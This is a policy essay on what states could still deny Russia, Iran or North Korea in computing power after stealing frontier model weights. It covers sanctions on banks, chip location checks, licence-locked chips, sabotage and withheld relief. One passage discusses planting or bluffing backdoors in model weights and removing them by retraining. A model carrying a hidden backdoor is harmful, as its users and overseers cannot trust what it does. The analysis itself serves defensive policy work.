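A stolen model stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, while newer models improve quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the best new models would within a year handle tasks eight times as long as the stolen model could. Anthropic also describes a test in which models try to reproduce published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the best ones had practically solved the test.

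The lead over free models may disappear even sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 the top closed model was 3.3% ahead of the top open one, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Anthropic's rating was 1,503 and DeepSeek's was 1,424. Arena's ratings imitate chess ratings, and under the chess formula a 79-point gap means voters prefer the stronger model about 61% of the time.

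A 3.3% lead on Arena hardly justifies stealing a model to run a national chatbot, since the same servers could run a free, documented model without a diplomatic scandal. But Arena votes mostly reflect everyday questions. The lead could be much larger in finding software flaws or completing tasks that take many hours, which is the sort of work a thief would want the model for.

How much a stolen model's age matters depends on what it is used for. It can find software flaws that nobody has noticed, but companies with newer models will gradually find and fix the same flaws. Most of its value to hackers may therefore come in the first months, when delays in adapting it to unfamiliar chips would hurt them most. Its information on chemistry or missile engineering doesn't expire, so a weapons team could keep using it for years on the same one or two servers, even if newer models are better.

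## What can still be denied after a theft

Suppose that Russia, Iran or North Korea has copied the weights of a frontier model and that the United States has found out. A pessimist could argue that no compute denial remains to be imposed:

1. The law already refuses these states everything it can refuse.
2. Enforcement cannot stop small quantities of hardware.
3. Small quantities are enough to run stolen weights.

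The pessimist is right about a small team of hackers or weapons designers, which needs only a server or two. But the argument doesn't apply to a thief who wants to run a national service or train a better model. It also leaves out the banks, dealers and host governments that these states depend on, which still have a lot to lose.

### Pressure on banks and dealers

The embargoes leave the United States almost no further restrictions to impose on the three states themselves, but it can still threaten the people who sell to them. When the US Treasury sanctions a company, any foreign bank that knowingly handles its payments risks secondary sanctions. The bank could lose its dollar accounts and payment channels, according to FREE Policy Briefs, a series on the economics of eastern Europe. A bank in Shenzhen might earn a few thousand dollars from the sale of a server, so it has good reason to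 refuse the payment if the buyer looks at all Russian.

The Treasury has had a broad version of this power since December 2023. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base* describes an executive order that covers foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's arms industry. Similar powers over banks dealing with Iran and North Korea are older.

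The Treasury can still use these powers against more banks, because it has to decide on each bank separately, and the threat alone has had some effect. In February 2024, before the Treasury had sanctioned any foreign bank under the order, its deputy secretary, Wally Adeyemo, said that the order was "putting sand in the gears" of Russia's purchasing, as ThePrint reported. He was defending his own department's policy, but a year later the economist Elina Ribakova (2025) told a US congressional commission that the threat had significantly hindered payments and even trade between China and Russia. India's sales of electronics to Russia also collapsed within about two months of an American warning to Indian banks.

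After a theft, the Treasury could sanction dozens of server dealers in a day and warn the banks that serve them. Some dealers and banks would find ways around this. A small Chinese bank with no dollar business has little to lose and could specialise in payments from Russia. The largest Chinese banks have the most to lose, but they may doubt that Washington would punish them, because doing so would also disrupt American trade. Dealers can also register new companies faster than officials can sanction the old ones.

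Earlier financial sanctions barely affected Chinese sellers. Jiao, an economist, estimates that the first measures cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, reduced American exports to Russia by 53% and Chinese exports by less than 5%. Those measures targeted Russian banks, so a Chinese exporter could take payment through another Russian bank. Secondary sanctions put the exporter's own bank at risk. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a Bank of Finland study based on an economic model, finds that heavier use of secondary sanctions reduces the incentive to re-export and impedes Russia's access to advanced technology. The Indian case is probably better evidence, even though it concerned ordinary electronics, because the study's results depend on its model's assumptions.

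Washington has recently made its threats less believable. In September 2026 President Trump signed the Graham Act, which provides for tariffs of up to 100% on all goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas, but he waived the Act's sanctions and tariffs four weeks later. CBS News had expected China and India to be affected most (*Trump signs Russia sanctions bill championed by Lindsey Graham*, 2026). Under a related provision, a country can face the tariffs because of what traders on its territory do, even if its government is not involved, according to Legal 500's *Graham Act Codifies Russia Sanctions, But Presidential Waiver Defers Most Risk* (2026). Congress could copy that design for countries that tolerate chip diversion, but after the waiver a banker in Shenzhen would have less reason to take the threat seriously.

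Washington could also act through transit and host countries. It could, for example, extend the licence rule of November 2026 to India, or make Kazakhstan's chip licences conditional on turning Russian customers away. The licence condition would be most effective before the chips are delivered, because a government still waiting for 45,000 accelerators has more reason to cooperate.

### What China might want in return

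China supplies most of Russia's imported electronics, and traders in Hong Kong and Shenzhen could supply all three states. Unless China helped block these sales, American pressure on other countries would leave the largest source open.

The main argument that China might help comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher, a former Google chief executive and the founder of an AI data company. They compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They think China could come to see AI chips the same way.

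This seems plausible for North Korea. Its hackers steal wherever there is money, and a frontier model would help them break into Chinese companies too. It is much less convincing for Russia, because China has kept supplying Russia despite many chances to cut it off. But Ribakova found that most of the two countries' big joint projects existed only on paper, so China's support for Russia has limits when the cost is high.

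The United States would probably have to offer something, and better chips are the obvious offer. But Congress is about to make that harder. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B300, to China for at least 18 months, as Eastland reported in early December. The Match Act, which Congress is also considering, would press American allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). New restrictions can help a negotiator who is free to relax them in exchange for a concession, but a president bound by these laws would have less to trade.

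### Whether leaky enforcement can limit large purchases

Customs services won't catch every smuggled shipment, but they are more likely to catch part of a large purchase than a small one. Suppose, for illustration, that officials intercept 5% of smuggled shipments. A buyer who needs one shipment would have a 95% chance of receiving it, while a buyer who needs 80 would have less than a 2% chance of receiving them all. The larger buyer could bear the loss of four shipments, but investigators can use a seized server to trace the dealer, the bank account and the remaining orders.

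The best counterexample is the Mumbai pharmaceutical company that reportedly sold more than 1,000 H100 servers to Russia in five months of 2024. The company apparently declared those sales openly to customs, and nobody stopped them in time. If enforcement can miss a thousand servers in one place, it doesn't guarantee a limit of tens of servers. Imports of complete servers have probably fallen a lot since then, which suggests the limit has become tighter, but the evidence comes mostly from companies that sell servers.

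Sanctions reduced Russia's imports of banned goods, but rerouting made up for part of the loss, according to the most careful study of Russia's trade as a whole. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) compared Russian imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods through 2023. Imports of a banned product from countries that had banned it fell by 55% relative to other imports, while imports of the same products from China, Turkey and other friendly countries rose by almost 150%. Russian customs records list both the country of shipment and the country of origin, so the economists could tell that nearly all of this increase was rerouting, with few new substitutes made in the friendly countries. Even after the rerouting, total imports of sanctioned products were down by 27%.

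A 27% loss is serious for an economy. Firms that had relied on the banned goods lost 14% of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. But a loss of that size would hardly stop a state from building a data centre, since a buyer that ordered 1,000 servers and received 730 could still do most of what it had planned. The 27% is also an average over thousands of products. Accelerators may be easier to control than most because so few companies make them, or harder because a single van can carry a very valuable load of chips.

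Enforcement also limits large purchases by making them expensive. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised the prices of export-controlled goods by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for buyers elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland paper, found that Russia often paid drastically more for sanctioned goods, even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. The exact size of these markups is uncertain. KSE (2026) warns that such estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat outliers and choose a benchmark price, and its own alternative methods sometimes gave contradictory results.

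For accelerators, the Shenzhen price of at least $3 million for a B300 server in November, against about $500,000 in the United States, is more direct evidence. An intelligence service would pay the extra $2.5 million for one server without much thought. The 2,700 servers at the top of the range for training a successor would cost $8.1 billion instead of $1.35 billion, if anyone had that many to sell. (Chinese demand explains part of the markup, so sanctions deserve only some of the credit.)

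### Which uses would run short of hardware

A team running 10 to 50 agents needs one B300 server or a few older ones. Russia already has far more than that. Iran and North Korea have no confirmed modern accelerators, but either country could probably find a dealer willing to sell it a server. North Korea could pay for one with the cryptocurrency it steals in a week. Denying compute will almost certainly fail to prevent this use, which may be the most dangerous of the four.

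Russia could perhaps run 7,000 to 7,500 research or coding agents, more than the 5,000 at the bottom of the range for this use but far short of 30,000. Its pre-war A100s could run perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 of these, if they all work. The 1,000 H100 servers reportedly sold through Mumbai could run about 5,500 more, if joined in pairs that run 11 agents each. But the state would have to take the servers from the many companies that presumably own them. The November 2026 decree lets it claim only a tenth of private data-centre capacity, and taking the rest would shut down a good part of Russian business computing.

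Newer chips make this use much harder to deny, since 13 to 80 B300 servers would cover the whole range. If enforcement misses tens of the newest servers, the thief gets this use as well. Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so the number of servers needed will probably keep falling. Officials who want to limit a thief should therefore worry less about how many chips get through than about how new they are.

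Denial works better against a national chatbot, the use that other countries have least reason to fear. Running one would take about 200 B300 servers or 1,200 H200 servers. Russia might reach half of that with its known and reported stock, while Iran and North Korea would start from nothing.

Training a successor five times larger than the stolen model would take thousands of servers linked in one place for months. None of the three states is known to have anything close to this. A purchase of that size would have to get past manufacturers, banks and customs officers repeatedly, and the finished data centre would draw tens of megawatts and be visible in satellite images. Existing controls probably already prevent such a purchase, so the most useful thing governments could do after a theft is not relax them.

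### Passing the weights to a partner

A thief short of hardware could give the weights to a country that has more. At 4 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and an ordinary gigabit internet connection could send it in a little over an hour. That country could run the model in its own data centres and let the thief use it remotely, so nobody would have to smuggle hardware.

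North Korea could trade a stolen model to Russia for access to computing power. North Korea has skilled hackers but almost no known AI hardware, while Russia has accelerators and already buys North Korean weapons. China would be a far better-equipped partner for either. There is no public evidence that any of the three states has made such a trade.

Russia could also trade stolen weights to China for chips. Huawei could easily make the few thousand accelerators that would transform Russia's AI computing power, but China has had little reason to send them. The weights of a model better than anything in China might give it one. China's past behavior might therefore not predict what it would sell to Russia after a theft.

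A thief that shares the model cannot take the copy back, and its partner could use the model against it or repair the software flaws that the thief was hoping to exploit. A partner that hosts the model can also read the thief's questions. China may not need to trade for a copy, either. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that AI companies can protect their weights against the most capable states, in which case Chinese intelligence could steal the same model.

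Threatening the partner would work only if that country had something to lose. Russia is already under nearly every sanction, so a threat to punish it for running a North Korean copy would do little to deter it. China has more to lose because it still buys some American chips, sells a great deal to American customers and uses the dollar system. But officials would have to prove that a model running in a closed Chinese data centre was the stolen one, probably by relying on intelligence they would rather not reveal.

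### What theft adds to a free model

All three states can download Mistral Large 4 or DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it on the same servers that a stolen model would need. A theft would give them only the stolen model's advantage over the best free one.

Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, the stolen model could complete tasks about twice as long as free models can if they trail it by four months, and four times as long if they trail by eight. A chatbot user would barely notice the difference, but it might matter a great deal to a hacking unit, since GPT-6 Astra completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack far more often than the OpenAI model tested before it.

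Because these states can also download free models, part of the case for denying them accelerators doesn't depend on a theft. Delaying a thief's access to computing power can also be nearly as good as denying it. Suppose free models trail the stolen one by six months, and sanctions, bank refusals and missing software hold the thief up for that long. By the time the stolen model is running, the thief could have downloaded something about as good. Russian suppliers already report waiting about six months for GPU servers. A team that already has a suitable server loses only the time it spends getting the software to work.

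In some fields the advantage could last longer. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree never to publish the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. If developers kept to that agreement, free models would not catch up in that field, and a stolen model would stay valuable for years. They also argue that publishing such weights might be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists could use them. A state that steals the weights has good reason to keep them private, but it may protect them no better than the company did.

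### Chips that report where they are

Several proposals would have accelerators help enforce the rules. The simplest is a location check. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only it holds and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes sets an upper limit on how far away the chip is. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends the number to a chip in Moscow, more than 8,000 kilometres away, the reply will take at least about 50 milliseconds to arrive. A smuggler can slow the reply down and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

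Hendrycks and colleagues say that measurements from several such servers could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to tell which country it is in. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge the method highly effective and think it could be ready within about a year, because recent chips can already sign messages in this way. But the method reveals little while the chip's server is in a crate or a warehouse, where much of the reselling takes place.

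Smugglers can deceive inspectors who visit a warehouse. American prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. The men allegedly put non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of the missing servers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which is hard to do if the chips are in another country. They also want private auditors to do much of the checking, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

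Congress is close to requiring something of this kind. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. A draft that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that this draft would accept "periodic" inspections in place of location signals, and a dealer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

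Like the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, the Chip Security Act is due to become part of the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, but Eastland notes that it has passed one every year for half a century.

The industry's technical objection has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that "of course we can do this". The representatives did not put this in writing. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which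 can track processors' locations.

None of this affects accelerators already in Russia. Their owners will not install tracking software, and they can run a model without connecting the machines to the internet. A location check also only detects that a chip has moved and does not stop it from working. The checks would be useful earlier in the supply chain. If a B300 server in Malaysia stopped reporting or turned up in the wrong country, investigators would know within days which buyer to question and could block that buyer's next order.

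Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the maker or a government keeps renewing their licence. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include an offline version of this scheme and caps on how much computing a chip may do. They acknowledge that many such mechanisms are not ready. Another design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each counting down an allowance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

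Ansari cites an estimate that chips which measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. He also thinks designers should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, since they cannot make tamper-proof ones. That is sensible under a treaty with inspections, but no inspector would see a broken seal on a server in Pyongyang. And a cap meant to stop large training runs might not stop a single server from running a stolen model.

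### Sabotage and attack

If a state already has the weights and the machines, the remaining way to deny it compute is to damage the machines. Hendrycks and colleagues make the best-known case for sabotaging AI projects. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI, so each would disable the other's project if it came too close. They expect countries to hold back because each knows this, and they call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

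Their proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- spying on a project;
- covertly degrading its training or making its chips fail more often;
- openly attacking its data centres or power supply over a network;
- bombing the data centres or power plants;
- wider hostilities.

This scheme ranks stealing model weights at the same level of escalation as covert sabotage. A victim that answered a theft with covert sabotage would therefore be replying in kind, while one that answered with bombs would be escalating by two levels. The paper describes physical attacks as probably unnecessary.

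Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, have questioned whether the doctrine would keep the peace even between superpowers. A government may not know how far a rival has got, so it could attack too early or too late, and it may not know which sites to hit. Nobody has agreed which AI project would justify a strike, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on an attack that everyone would recognise.

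A theft makes these problems worse. The doctrine is meant to stop a project before it finishes, but a stolen model is already finished, and destroying one data centre does not destroy copies stored elsewhere. A single server is also harder to find than a large training centre, which is easy to see from space, because it could be in any government basement. Sabotage can therefore hinder a national service or a training run, but it does not stop the small team from working.

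Some kinds of sabotage could reach even a small team. In 2024 Israel sold Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives hidden inside, through companies it had set up. An intelligence service could pose as a dealer and sell a thief a server that leaked its data or introduced errors that were hard to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights. The announcement might work even as a bluff, because a thief who couldn't rule out a backdoor would have to test the model carefully before trusting it with secret work. A real backdoor has to be in place before the theft, and the thief might remove it with further training.

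The risks of using military force differ greatly between the three countries. Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States has already fought a war with it this year, so a strike on an Iranian data centre would be one more attack in an existing conflict. North Korea has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to severely damage Seoul, and its leaders might see an attack on a government computing centre as the start of an attempt to overthrow them. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and an American president seems very unlikely to risk attacking it to stop computing work that Russia could move to another building.

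Ukraine was already fighting a full-scale war with Russia when it struck Yandex with drones in October 2026, so the strikes added little to its risks. They therefore do not show that others could do the same. Yandex also says its supercomputers survived the strikes.

### Relief that could be withheld

A state under an almost total embargo can still lose the prospect of getting out of it. In the autumn of 2026, getting out was a practical possibility for Russia.

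According to Daily Sabah's *Russia, US eye new joint projects as diesel deal faces sanctions hurdles*, the Kremlin's envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, spoke in October of joint data centres with the United States. He added that officials were discussing how to lift some sanctions and that projects could start before the war in Ukraine ended. BusinessToday's *From diesel to data* (2026) reported that neither the American government nor any American technology company had confirmed the data-centre talks.

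Russia did receive other relief. The Treasury had issued a licence for trade in Russian diesel that runs to April 2027, and Trump had waived the Graham Act's new penalties. After a theft, he could let the licence lapse, end the waiver and call off any talks. He could do all of this quickly, without a new law or help from allies. The United States would lose some diesel that it wanted in order to hold down fuel prices, and perhaps some influence over the war.

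The Graham Act makes this easier by leaving the president penalties he can impose. But it also makes this harder, because it wrote many of the existing sanctions on Russia into law, which Legal 500 explains limits his power to lift them alone. If Moscow doubts that Trump can deliver lasting relief, it will not give up much to keep the offer open. Dmitriev has complained that the Act could shut down investment between the two countries.

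It is also unclear what Washington would ask Russia to do. Russia could hand over a disk and promise that it had deleted every other copy, but nobody could check. Washington could hope at most for restraint that others can observe, such as fewer cyberattacks or no deal to pass the weights on. The threat is probably more useful for deterring a theft than for remedying one.

Iran and North Korea have less to lose in this way. The Graham Act extended one of the main American sanctions laws on Iran until 2031 (Ruthven 2026, *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law*), so Iran has little reason to expect early relief. North Korea has been under heavy sanctions for decades and earns billions from hacking and arms sales despite them.

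Sanctions relief could also supply the hardware that the embargo keeps out. A joint data centre in Russia might hold thousands of modern accelerators. If Russia later stole a model, or already had one, it could seize the building and run the model there. American negotiators would have to consider this risk before a theft, because nothing they withheld afterwards would recover the chips.

### The measures compared

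The speeds and costs below are rough judgements. "Larger uses" means thousands of agents, a national chatbot or training a successor.

| Measure | What it would limit | Speed | Cost to those who impose it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary sanctions on banks and dealers | Larger uses, unless a few dozen of the newest servers get through | Weeks to months | Friction with China and India, some harm to lawful trade | Fairly good for Russian electronics, thin for servers |
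| Conditions on transit and host countries | Larger uses, including on rented machines | Days to close an account, months for new rules | Lost chip sales, strained relations | The main rule is too new to judge |
| A bargain with China | Larger uses | Months to years | Concessions on chips or trade | No such bargain exists |
| Pressure on a partner that runs the weights | Larger uses in the partner's data centres | Months, because proof is hard | High if the partner is China | None |
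| Location checks on new chips | Later purchases of the newest servers | From about the end of 2027 if the Act passes | Moderate, for software and audits | Sound in principle, untested against determined smugglers |
| Chips that need a renewable licence | Potentially all four uses, on future chips only | 2032 or later | High, including distrust among foreign buyers | Designs and proposals |
| Covert sabotage | Mainly large clusters, occasionally a single server | Months of preparation | Retaliation if discovered | Precedents outside AI |
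| Military strikes | Large data centres at known sites | Days once someone finds the site | War, possibly nuclear | Yandex lost services, but says its supercomputers survived |
| Withheld relief | How openly Russia uses or shares the model | Days to impose, slow to change behaviour | Lost trade and diplomatic influence | Inference from the 2026 talks |
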